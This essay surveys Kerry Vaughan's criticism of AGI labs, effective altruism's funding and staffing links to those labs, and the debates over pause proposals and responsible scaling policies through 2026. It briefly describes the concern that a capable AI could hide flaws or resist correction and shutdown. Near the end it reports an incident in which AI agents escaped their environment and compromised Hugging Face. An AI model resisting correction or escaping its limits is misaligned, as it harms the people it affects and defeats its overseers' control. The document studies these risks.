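# Kerry Vaughan's support for pausing frontier AI development

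## Who Kerry Vaughan is and how effective altruism became tied to AI labs

Kerry Vaughan, who also goes by Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, is a former organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Since 2022 Vaughan has publicly criticised companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Vaughan's main charge is that it is reckless to build AGI while knowing the risks. Vaughan first made this charge before the public argument over a pause took off in 2023 with an open letter and the founding of PauseAI, a campaign group. By then Vaughan had spent five years helping to build EA, which gave some of these companies early money and staff.

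### From the Centre for Effective Altruism to Leverage Research

According to *Kerry Vaughan*, a profile on the effective altruism movement's own website, Vaughan worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from 2014 to 2019. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded CEA, describes its job as growing and maintaining the movement. Vaughan has a PhD in philosophy, focused on applied ethics and value theory, and before joining CEA ran the technology and innovation department of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a $1.5 billion philanthropy.

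In early 2015 Vaughan launched EA Ventures, a CEA project. *Announcing Effective Altruism Ventures* set out the theory that new organisations would appear once somebody signalled that funding was available. Vaughan's team planned to vet applicants, drop any with no plausible chance of doing more good than the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and introduce the best to donors. The project moved little money, and a commenter looking back some years later knew of only two grants, one of which supported AI safety work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

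EA Ventures was part of Effective Altruism Outreach, a small team inside CEA that also ran the movement's main conference, EA Global. The team's end-of-year appeal, *Effective Altruism Outreach Winter Fundraiser*, lists $353,500 from donors including the philosopher Peter Singer and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In an online comment, Vaughan also named Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a funder. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried both later invested in Anthropic.

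In *Movement Development II*, a 2015 talk at EA Global in San Francisco, Vaughan was already asking what "existential risks" the movement faced. The fundraiser names four they discussed there: newcomers arriving faster than a community can pass on its norms, failure to coordinate, ossification, and a decline in the quality of the community's reasoning. Their remedy then was more infrastructure, such as conferences, a forum and a handbook, so that the movement could grow quickly without going wrong.

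After CEA, Vaughan moved to Leverage Research, a non-profit institute with a long and uneasy relationship to EA. Leverage Research (2023) dates its founding to 2011 and the break-up of its original research group to mid-2019, after which it reorganised and began a programme on the history of science. Vaughan introduced themselves in a forum discussion of the new plans, *Why is Leverage working on psychology?*, as the programme manager for early stage science, the study of how young fields make their first discoveries. They still had that title in January 2022, when Fowler (2022) interviewed them for *Kerry Vaughan on the history of science and building intellectually generative communities*. According to Fowler, their interests included the historical link between failures of scientific ethics and slowdowns in scientific advance.

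That interest is close to Leverage's emphasis on "responsible" science. The institute lists AI research, along with experiments that alter the abilities of viruses, as work whose risks may outweigh its potential benefits. This is the position of Vaughan's employer and not necessarily Vaughan's own.

The Leverage job affected how some people in EA received Vaughan's criticism. Leverage had apologised for being too adversarial towards neighbouring organisations and for acting unilaterally in building the movement. When FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Vaughan wrote about Bankman-Fried's earlier conduct, another forum user brought up the job and called Leverage a cult. Vaughan answered that they saw the organisation's history and current work very differently, and that the dispute had nothing to do with their specific claims. That seems logically right, but readers knew that Vaughan was then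 working outside the movement for an organisation that had quarrelled with it in the past.

### What a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Work that makes these models more powerful is called capabilities research, and much of the argument below is about whether it can be kept separate from safety research.

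The worry about losing control starts with how developers make these systems. They train a model on large amounts of data, adjusting it until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they have only imperfect ways of checking what aims or habits it has picked up. In a weak system, a bad habit is a nuisance that someone can correct, but a system that could out-plan its developers might hide the problem or resist correction, and people might find out too late to shut it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conveyed how odd this situation is by comparing it to Ford admitting that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people and describing this as a long-term research challenge (quoted in Willison, 2025).

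Some critics dismiss talk of extinction as publicity by AI companies. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected this in testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, pointing out that the concern is decades old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. The concern has not faded as the companies have grown. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He worried less about what current models can do than about people using AI to make AI more intelligent.

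People who share this worry can want quite different things:

| Policy | What happens to frontier training | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | It continues at a slower pace | Depends on the measure |
| Temporary pause | It stops above a set level of capability or computing power | On a fixed date |
| Conditional pause | It stops above a set level of capability or computing power | When developers meet a safety condition |
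| Permanent ban | It stops | Never, unless lawmakers repeal the ban |

These are easy to confuse, which muddles the debate. For example, if six months is too short to achieve anything, that counts against a temporary pause but is, if anything, a reason to prefer a conditional one. A conditional pause could last for decades if nobody meets the condition, which makes it hard to distinguish from a ban in practice. Someone could also think building AGI is reckless, and refuse to fund it or work on it, without endorsing any of the four. This matters for Vaughan because criticizing the people building AGI does not by itself amount to proposing a law or a treaty.

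### Money, staff and job advice

OpenAI began in 2015 with AI risk as part of its stated purpose. Vaughan wrote on Twitter in 2022 that conversations about existential risk had seemed foundational to its creation. Only a small circle of people funded work on AI risk at the time. Yampolskiy, in one paper, thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, and Tallinn and EA Ventures, for partly funding his safety research. Musk co-founded OpenAI, Tallinn became an early investor in Anthropic, the institute published the 2023 pause letter, and EA Ventures was Vaughan's project.

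The largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It grew out of a close partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation responsible for giving away that fortune, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates to June 2012. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant was controversial in the movement by the time Vaughan began criticising the labs. In *Transcript of Twitter discussion on EA from June 2022*, one participant cited the $30 million and called AI capabilities probably the most dangerous thing anyone could fund.

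Vaughan had helped to bring Open Philanthropy and the wider movement closer together. In *EA Funds beta launch*, Vaughan (2017) introduced four funds that let donors pool their money by cause and leave the choice of charities to an expert. Open Philanthropy programme officers ran all four. Part of the case for the funds was that even the worst case would be decent for donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement. If a fund manager found nothing new to support and gave to a charity that Open Philanthropy already backed, Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount and spend the money elsewhere. The donation would then do at least as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar.

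In the same text, Vaughan warned that giving Open Philanthropy staff control of more money could narrow the range of worldviews behind grants and bias funding decisions. Vaughan also disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who managed two of the four funds, was a trustee of CEA, which might receive money from one of the funds. The plan was to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of the fund managers to half or less after a three-month trial.

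On 31 August 2022 Vaughan returned to the subject with a Twitter thread about how Open Philanthropy's money had changed the movement. Others were uneasy about money that year too. On the EA Forum, jenn (2025) recalls a widely felt shift in the movement's atmosphere just before FTX collapsed, and quotes a warning from April 2022 that word of easy money had got out. But Vaughan had been concerned about Open Philanthropy since at least 2017, when they treated the problem as a fault in a trial version that more fund managers would fix.

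Staff may have mattered more than grants. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, traces how people who joined AI companies for the sake of safety ended up advancing capabilities. Dario Amodei, the lead author of an influential early paper on AI safety, pushed to scale up language models at OpenAI, arguing in part that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Other safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human judges prefer. It was meant to be a step towards controlling advanced systems, but it also helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use.

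How much the method helped is disputed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without it. The essay's author doubts this because, in OpenAI's own results, human raters preferred a small model trained this way to one more than a hundred times its size. The essay relies on memory in places, and it is most persuasive where the author gives evidence against themselves. They once voted down a post that questioned the community's silence about AI companies, and now think they did so out of fear of alienating OpenAI. The author counts very few public discussions of the problem before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Vaughan's first threads on the labs came some months before the release.

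Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in its first funding round, and FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. But Wei Dai, a computer scientist with a long history in AI safety discussions, declined to invest, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

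Tallinn has defended his decision. His policy, roughly, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised the same money from venture capitalists without him. This is plausible, so although people who feared AGI paid for its development, AGI might not be further off if they had refused. Tallinn concedes that the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate. He also thinks that having investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he finds this unclear.

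80,000 Hours tied effective altruism to the labs through recruitment. MacAskill co-founded it in 2011 to advise people on careers that do the most good, and its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. After ChatGPT's release, a critic complained to 80,000 Hours staff that some of these jobs had little to do with safety, including IT support, product management and general software engineering. The staff removed one software engineering listing because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement, but they left others up. There is a reasonable case for sending people who are worried about AI to work at the labs, since they can influence colleagues and speak out if something goes badly wrong, but it is much stronger for safety researchers than for IT support staff.

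Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, has said that AI safety ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he is quite uncertain. His own position shows how hard it was to stay independent of this network. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* he lists Open Philanthropy and FTX's charitable fund among Lightcone's main funders.

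By late 2025 some people in EA expected money to flow the other way, from people working in AI to EA. In December jenn wrote that many people working in AI knew of EA and planned to direct donations towards it, if they had not already started. jenn also passed on a rumour that Anthropic might go public in 2026.

### What survives of Vaughan's views

Vaughan's longer texts are mostly about funding, the health of the movement and the history of science. Vaughan makes the case against the AI companies mainly in short Twitter threads, some of which survive only in archived copies or in other people's quotations. Second-hand versions have also shaped the discussion. In 2022 Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and podcast host, summarized Vaughan's position in one sentence on Twitter and asked for reactions. The replies that people later copied to the EA Forum respond to Greenberg's wording.

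Vaughan's Twitter threads can make stronger accusations than Vaughan is prepared to defend at more length, as happened with FTX. After tweeting about what people in EA had known of Bankman-Fried, Vaughan posted a long forum comment explaining that they were passing on what friends had told them about the first six months of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and were not alleging that EA's leaders had known of any fraud. When someone disputed how widely the story had spread, Vaughan found the reply credible and accepted that their category of "EA leadership" had probably been too broad. They also asked critics to explain what was unfair in the thread and offered to issue a correction.

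## 2022: Vaughan's argument that building AGI while knowing the risks is reckless

By June 2022 Vaughan was criticising the AGI companies on Twitter. Spencer Greenberg summarised his view for his own followers: groups who knew the risks of AGI and tried to build it anyway were "recklessly putting the world in danger". Greenberg asked for reactions both to the charge and to Vaughan being the one making it. Vaughan's old movement had done a lot to get these companies started.

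### The steps of the argument

The charge depends mostly on the word "recklessly". Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in many US states, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. People who should have noticed the risk but didn't are only negligent. Vaughan was making a moral accusation, not a legal one, but the same distinction explains why it matters so much what the builders knew.

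Greenberg's sentence is too short to be a full argument. Spelled out, it needs some steps that he does not attribute to Vaughan:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The builders know that AGI could be catastrophic | Greenberg attributes it to Vaughan, and Vaughan's own question about OpenAI assumes something close to it |
| Nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe | Added here; many people worried about AI believe it |
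| Building it endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk | Greenberg attributes the danger to the world to Vaughan; the point about consent is added |
| So the builders are acting recklessly | Greenberg attributes it to Vaughan |
| So they should stop | Added here; Greenberg's summary ends with the accusation |

The argument needs these additions because knowing about a danger makes a builder reckless only if the builder can't control it or has no right to impose it. Aircraft manufacturers know that aeroplanes can crash, but people don't call them reckless, because engineers know a great deal about preventing crashes and passengers choose to fly.

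Even if the builders are being reckless, it also doesn't follow that they must stop. A reckless driver can usually fix the problem by slowing down. The builders would have to stop altogether only if no amount of care available to them now would be enough, which is a much stronger claim than that they are being careless.

### Did the builders know?

Michael Page, an AI policy researcher, replied to Greenberg that he favoured the conversation but thought its premise was wrong, because in his view people building AGI were not aware of the risks. He thought nobody had laid out the case for those risks very clearly, and that people in EA tended to assume it rather than argue it. He added that anyone who says a technology will kill everybody rightly faces a high burden of proof.

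Vaughan was surprised, because existential risk had seemed foundational to OpenAI's creation. "I would have thought this was relatively widely discussed there," Vaughan wrote, and asked if that was not the case. Page answered "In short, correct," with a placeholder for the necessary caveats and disclaimers, confirming that it was not relatively widely discussed at OpenAI.

This exchange is some of the best evidence of what Vaughan believed at the time, because it is in their own words. It shows that they expected OpenAI staff to have talked about extinction and were willing to ask someone who disagreed. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Page gave only his own impression, briefly and without the caveats, and was answering a question about how widely people discussed the risk, not what the company's leaders believed.

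The leaders are harder to excuse. Around the time OpenAI was founded, its co-founder Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of AI safety. Altman may have been half joking, but neither man could claim he hadn't heard of the risks.

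In 2022, then, OpenAI's founders may have known about the risks while its employees mostly didn't think about them. One LessWrong user who read the exchange concluded that people who had started OpenAI to reduce AI risk had failed to make sure that their hires believed in it. Another thought that OpenAI might not have been able to insist on this and still recruit top researchers, and said that none of the couple of people they knew at DeepMind worked there mainly to reduce risks to civilisation. That is a tiny sample, and someone can be well aware of a risk without having taken the job because of it.

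Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that OpenAI had ever been the kind of organisation Vaughan's question assumed. He gathered that Elon Musk had been scared of what Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might do with AGI, and that Altman was interested in doing "cool stuff with AI" regardless of the risk. Bensinger thought Altman and others at OpenAI had since come to understand the risk much better. If he is right, the charge of recklessness fits them better in 2022 than in 2015, because they kept building as they learned more.

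### Why the warning had not got through

Oliver Habryka was sceptical of Page's explanation. He thought it was just very hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good, and that better arguments would not help much. He cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to grasp a point if they are paid not to grasp it.

Habryka's reply partly supports Vaughan's charge. If employees do not know about the danger because they have avoided finding out, their ignorance is a weak excuse. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. But Habryka was describing self-deception, which is often not deliberate. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether someone has refused to listen to an argument or has listened and found it weak.

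Bensinger disagreed with both Page and Habryka. He responded to Page that there was a "giant, almost overwhelming pile" of introductions to the risk, and linked to more than forty. One, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was from 2016, five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. In response to Habryka, Bensinger pointed out that machine learning researchers often have other good job options, and could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning.

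His own explanation was that the information spread slowly because researchers who changed their minds rarely told their colleagues. AGI sounded like science fiction, and they did not want to look strange. Colleagues might also take the subject as an attack on the field. And most scientists were not used to the proposed remedies, which involved holding back research because of its long-term effects on society. Bensinger noted that people in EA keep returning to Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering experiments, partly because science has few examples like it.

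Several people who had worked in the industry described something similar. One had tried to raise larger risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI lab, and found that doing so came across as distracting, rude and a sign of low status, even over lunch. Another said that machine learning staff found it so hard to get their systems to do anything useful that they could not imagine one improving itself. A third partly blamed the reluctance on the "AI winters", the periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

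I find Bensinger's account of the silence more convincing than his claim that the case had already been made. The existence of many introductions doesn't show that they would persuade a sceptical engineer.

 

Someone who had worked in high-frequency trading, where programs act with little supervision, found the arguments weak. They suspected that the arguments were widely accepted in EA because unconvinced people lost interest and left the discussion. They wanted a case based on present computer systems instead of thought experiments, and wondered what fraction of randomly chosen machine learning researchers found the existing introductions persuasive. Surveying researchers on this would have done more to settle Page and Bensinger's disagreement than anything either wrote on Twitter.

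Bensinger's remedy was for people to say bluntly what they privately thought about AGI, even if it sounded weird, until the subject became normal. His example was from 2014, when a careful article by Stephen Hawking had little effect but Musk got people talking by remarking that AGI was like "summoning the demon". A reader objected that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, a sober book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important and counted its success as some evidence against Musk's approach, though he thought its contents were very strange despite the academic tone.

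The former lab researcher also doubted that any argument would do much. In their experience, engineers mostly decide which moral problems are theirs by watching what their peers reward and punish. That same month, prominent researchers had signed an open letter condemning Yannic Kilcher for training a language model on a notoriously hateful message board and letting it post there. They were quick to call this irresponsible because their community already cared about hate speech. On this view, Vaughan's public criticism might sway engineers where another introduction to AI risk would not, by making building AGI less respectable.

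### Builders who are unaware, and builders who are careful

Vaughan's charge, as Greenberg worded it, does not hold against a builder who does not know about the danger. Such a builder might still be negligent, and Bensinger's answer to Page about the burden of proof helps show why. He argued that people building a machine are responsible for checking their own work and should not impose "micromorts" (one-in-a-million chances of death) on everyone else. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be 1,000 micromorts for every person alive.

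Bensinger then corrected himself in a footnote, saying that a serious risk lowers the amount of evidence people need before they ought to investigate it, but not the amount they need to believe in it. He borrowed an illustration about a toll bridge, in which someone cautiously forecasting revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. This distinction seems right, and it means that the companies had to look into the case for extinction even if Page is right about the burden of proof and they did not have to accept it.

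Vaughan's argument is harder to apply to a careful builder. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a safety-minded company stays out of AGI and 15% if it takes part. By taking part, the company would knowingly run an enormous risk and still make everyone safer. Vaughan's argument therefore requires that the builders' participation make things worse, or at least no better, in addition to the risk being large and known to them.

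*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post, drafts the statement that a company in this position ought to make. The company would admit that AGI could cause human extinction, say that it wishes it did not have to build AGI, and explain why building it lowers the risk in present circumstances. It would also name specific, verifiable observations that would make it strongly consider stopping. According to the post, companies that will not say this should not be surprised if people think they are reckless. This is a sensible test, because a company that names no such observations can keep calling itself careful whatever happens.

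The careful builder's calculation is open to doubt. If Bensinger is right about Musk, fear of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI, and unease at OpenAI then helped to create Anthropic. Each company's founders could sincerely believe that theirs was safer than the last and still add to the pressure on every company to hurry. Another LessWrong user doubted that others would have taken the founders' place, because the founders had pursued AGI when the subject was nearly taboo and there were more obvious ways to make money. That argument is good for the 2010s but much weaker for the period after ChatGPT's release.

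Some people denied that capabilities research was harmful at all. One of them described a race between knowledge, which makes AI easier to align with human aims, and hardware, which makes dangerous AI easier to build. On this view, any research that does more than produce faster chips would help. But better algorithms also let people build powerful systems with less hardware, so the same discovery can make AI easier to align and dangerous AI easier to build.

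### The thread of 30 August 2022

On 30 August, the day before the thread about Open Philanthropy's money, Vaughan wrote that the community was coming to regard building AGI as "morally dubious". This is milder than "reckless", and he was describing other people's opinions more than making an argument.

There were signs of such a change. In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* after Altman and the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft. One reader responded with a parody whose narrator corrects misconceptions about the cigarette maker Philip Morris because a friend who works there asked him to. Another reader thought the comparison was overstated, because Philip Morris had probably deceived people more deliberately, but still felt that Hilton's post made OpenAI look safer than it was.

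Still, angry comments under one post are weak evidence of what a whole community thinks. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that summer against becoming hostile to the companies, and in December Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found a notable lack of interest in the idea among the people she knew. In a later comment, Stephen Fowler called it incredible that communities which nominally accept that AGI is a threat still consider it morally acceptable to help build it. He complained that OpenAI and Anthropic remained very influential among safety researchers, and that both benefited from confusion over the word "safety", which can mean preventing extinction or just making a chatbot behave. If Fowler is right, the change of mood Vaughan had noticed was real, but most people did not act on it.

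Neither the question to Page nor the remark about moral dubiousness is a call for a pause. A pause is a rule that must specify which training runs have to stop, who checks, and when they may start again. It must also bind people who have never heard of the risk or sincerely believe they are reducing it, and the charge of recklessness fits these people worst.

The argument comes closest to supporting a pause if it includes the further premise that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe. Building AGI would then be wrong only until somebody found out how, which is roughly the reasoning behind a conditional pause. But Vaughan could accept this and still think governments would enforce such a rule badly, or that persuading the builders to stop would work better than forcing them.

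## 2023 to 2026: the pause letter, PauseAI and whether labs can regulate themselves

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### What the 2023 letter asked for

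The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit the companies' compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

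There was no agreed way to tell before training whether a model would be "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, but gave no number and didn't explain who would verify the pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his early work on deep learning, opposed the letter, and Fortune (2023) reported his view that a moratorium would be unrealistic without government enforcement.

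The institute accepted that the rules it wanted would take more than six months to put in place. It thought the labs would privately like to pause but felt too much pressure from competitors, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure.

The letter is also unclear about what should have happened after six months if the safety rules weren't ready. On the EA Forum, one supporter argued that the companies should not resume until there was a way to assure safety. That fits the letter's aims, but six months is the only duration in the text, so a company could have waited six months and then resumed.

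The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but no major company paused. Fortune (2023) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called it helpful that people were starting to debate different approaches to safety, but the statement didn't commit the company to anything. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, his colleague Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed new laws and government commitments, but concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

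### PauseAI's longer pause

PauseAI wants something much more demanding, and its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explicitly rejects the six-month limit.

| | The 2023 letter | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI labs | Developers in every country, under a treaty |
| Above what level | More powerful than GPT-4 | More than a trillion parameters, more than 10^25 calculations in training, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's |
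| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| Condition for restarting | None stated | Broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely |
| How to check | No method given | Tracking sales of AI chips and looking for large computing sites |
| If someone refuses | Government moratorium | Sanctions, and possibly military action in extreme cases |

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A model falls under the pause if it crosses any one of the three thresholds. PauseAI added the threshold on abilities to catch small but dangerous models. It admits that this threshold is tricky to enforce because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. PauseAI would let regulators approve some larger training runs if their safety could be assured. It also supports pausing relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, though algorithms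 are harder to trace than chips.

The condition for resuming development matters most, and PauseAI describes it in more than one way. Sometimes it asks for broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to proceed safely. Elsewhere it says development should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. These conditions could be met decades apart. Good tests and a long safety record might persuade experts, but nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, and it may never be possible.

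PauseAI also changed its threshold for a pause. In October 2024 it still wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (PauseAI, 2024), but by February 2025 it was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). Several companies had passed GPT-4 by then, so a change made sense, but the new wording does not make clear whether developers would have to go back to an earlier level or only stop where they were.

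The letter also helped create the campaign's American branch. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, says in *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, that she founded PauseAI US after the letter because she saw an approach that nobody was trying. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* mentions two early protests she organised, one against Meta releasing its language models openly and one before the UK's AI summit. Her group also lobbies elected officials for a treaty.

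### What Vaughan has said about them

No statement by Vaughan about the letter or PauseAI seems to survive, and it is not known whether Vaughan signed the letter. Their name on the list might not prove that they did, because people maliciously added some false signatures in the first days, and the institute later vouched only for the names at the top.

The claim that Vaughan thinks a pause is better than trusting AI companies to regulate themselves also has no known source in Vaughan's own writing. The closest is a 2022 Twitter thread that described AI safety as a race between people building AGI and people trying to align it with human goals. Vaughan thought the second group would probably succeed if it had enough time, so "the actual enemy is time". In Vaughan's view, OpenAI and DeepMind existed to build AGI as fast as they could, so every day of successful work there slightly lowered the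 odds that the second group would succeed.

Vaughan then considered the defence that the companies' leaders, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, were "not psychopaths or morons" and so might build AGI but not deploy it until it was safe. Vaughan replied that the companies would still be using up the time left before someone built AGI, because their papers, the researchers they trained and the products they sold would all make it easier for other companies to build it. Holding back their own system, Vaughan argued, would help only if they could also stop everyone else. Vaughan ended by telling the companies, with an obscenity, to stop building AGI.

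A lab could keep every promise it made about deployment and still do the harm Vaughan described, so the argument is a strong objection to any form of self-regulation that lets training continue. But Vaughan was telling companies to stop, and didn't mention laws, treaties or a condition for restarting. Two other people brought up regulation on LessWrong. One quoted Vaughan's thread while proposing to overregulate AI deliberately to buy time, and the other remarked in the discussion that followed that industries usually promote self-regulation to avoid real regulation.

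### Why a company might not stop itself

PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that it does not expect any single company to pause, because the first to develop a new AI can make a lot of money. It doesn't expect any single country to pause either. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and if those rivals keep going, the world may be barely safer. So even executives who sincerely fear AGI have a reason to continue.

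Money also affects how a company judges its own safety. Under self-regulation, the company decides what counts as dangerous, runs the tests, interprets the results and pays for any delay. Tests of AI systems are often ambiguous, and a company can interpret ambiguous results in favour of release without anyone lying. Aguirre complained in 2024 that even companies that took safety seriously were experimenting until something became clearly dangerous, and only then considering a pause.

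### How a responsible scaling policy works

The companies' best answer is a responsible scaling policy, a published promise to add safeguards, or stop, when models reach stated danger levels. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. For each ability, it sets out the safeguards that such a model would need, including security against theft.
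3. It tests its models for these abilities as it scales them up.
4. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops until they are, and then continues.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended this approach in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). He disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy. He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, because it built public support for regulation, but he thought the campaign lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". He saw a good scaling policy as a concrete way to bring about a pause and a necessary first step.

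This approach has strong advantages. A company can adopt a scaling policy immediately, without waiting for a treaty. Its managers only have to agree on what would be too dangerous, not that AI already is, and that is much easier before they have a valuable model to protect. They also know what they have to do to resume development after a pause, which the 2023 letter left unclear.

Specialists also widely supported pausing when tests find danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could do this together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that AGI labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. Coordination would help with the competition problem, because a company that paused would not simply be handing the lead to a rival.

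Critics of the early policies doubted that they would ever constrain companies. They wanted companies to name specific tests and say exactly what would follow from each result, and one worried that politicians would think the companies had promised more than they had. Oliver Habryka did not expect Anthropic's conditions to make it stop. A defender answered that this was partly by design, since a company that gets its safeguards ready in time never needs to pause. That's fair, but it makes the policy hard to judge from outside, because a company that never pauses may have prepared well or may have set its thresholds too high.

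Anthropic's first policy left the standard for its fourth danger level, ASL-4, to be written later. When someone complained that the company still hadn't specified it, Hubinger replied that this was false. By then the policy contained two ASL-4 thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for automating AI research. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it in 2025, found that it reached neither, and published the details. Filling the gap in its policy and running the tests is evidence of restraint, but Anthropic also wrote the thresholds and decided that its own model fell below them.

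### What the labs did in 2026

By the summer of 2026, governments were visibly holding models back more than the companies' own policies were. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials examined its capabilities. These measures limited access to finished models but did not pause training. They show that outside pressure can make the leading companies hold back a product that competition would push them to sell.

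That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

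The endorsements are a modest sign of restraint, because the letter committed nobody to stopping and was much less demanding than the one from 2023. It does support the argument about competition, coming from people who were well placed to know. But it also creates a problem for Vaughan's 2022 thread. If no company can usefully stop alone, telling each of them to stop will not work, and someone has to make them all stop. There is no sign that Vaughan drew this conclusion.

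OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development that August, which is the best example of self-regulation in 2026. But it did so only in response to its AI agents escaping the environment they were supposed to stay in and compromising Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts that OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September and within days revealed that it had an even more powerful unreleased model. This sequence fits Aguirre's 2024 complaint quite well.

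OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He called racing ahead at all costs absurd. He deserves credit for saying so publicly, but he was also admitting that, by his own standard, it would soon be irresponsible for the companies to continue at full speed.

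Two days later Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support of Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This exposes a weakness in the policies Hubinger had championed. They require a company to stop when a model crosses a threshold without the right safeguards, but a company can comply at every step and still have no plan for the systems it ultimately wants to build.

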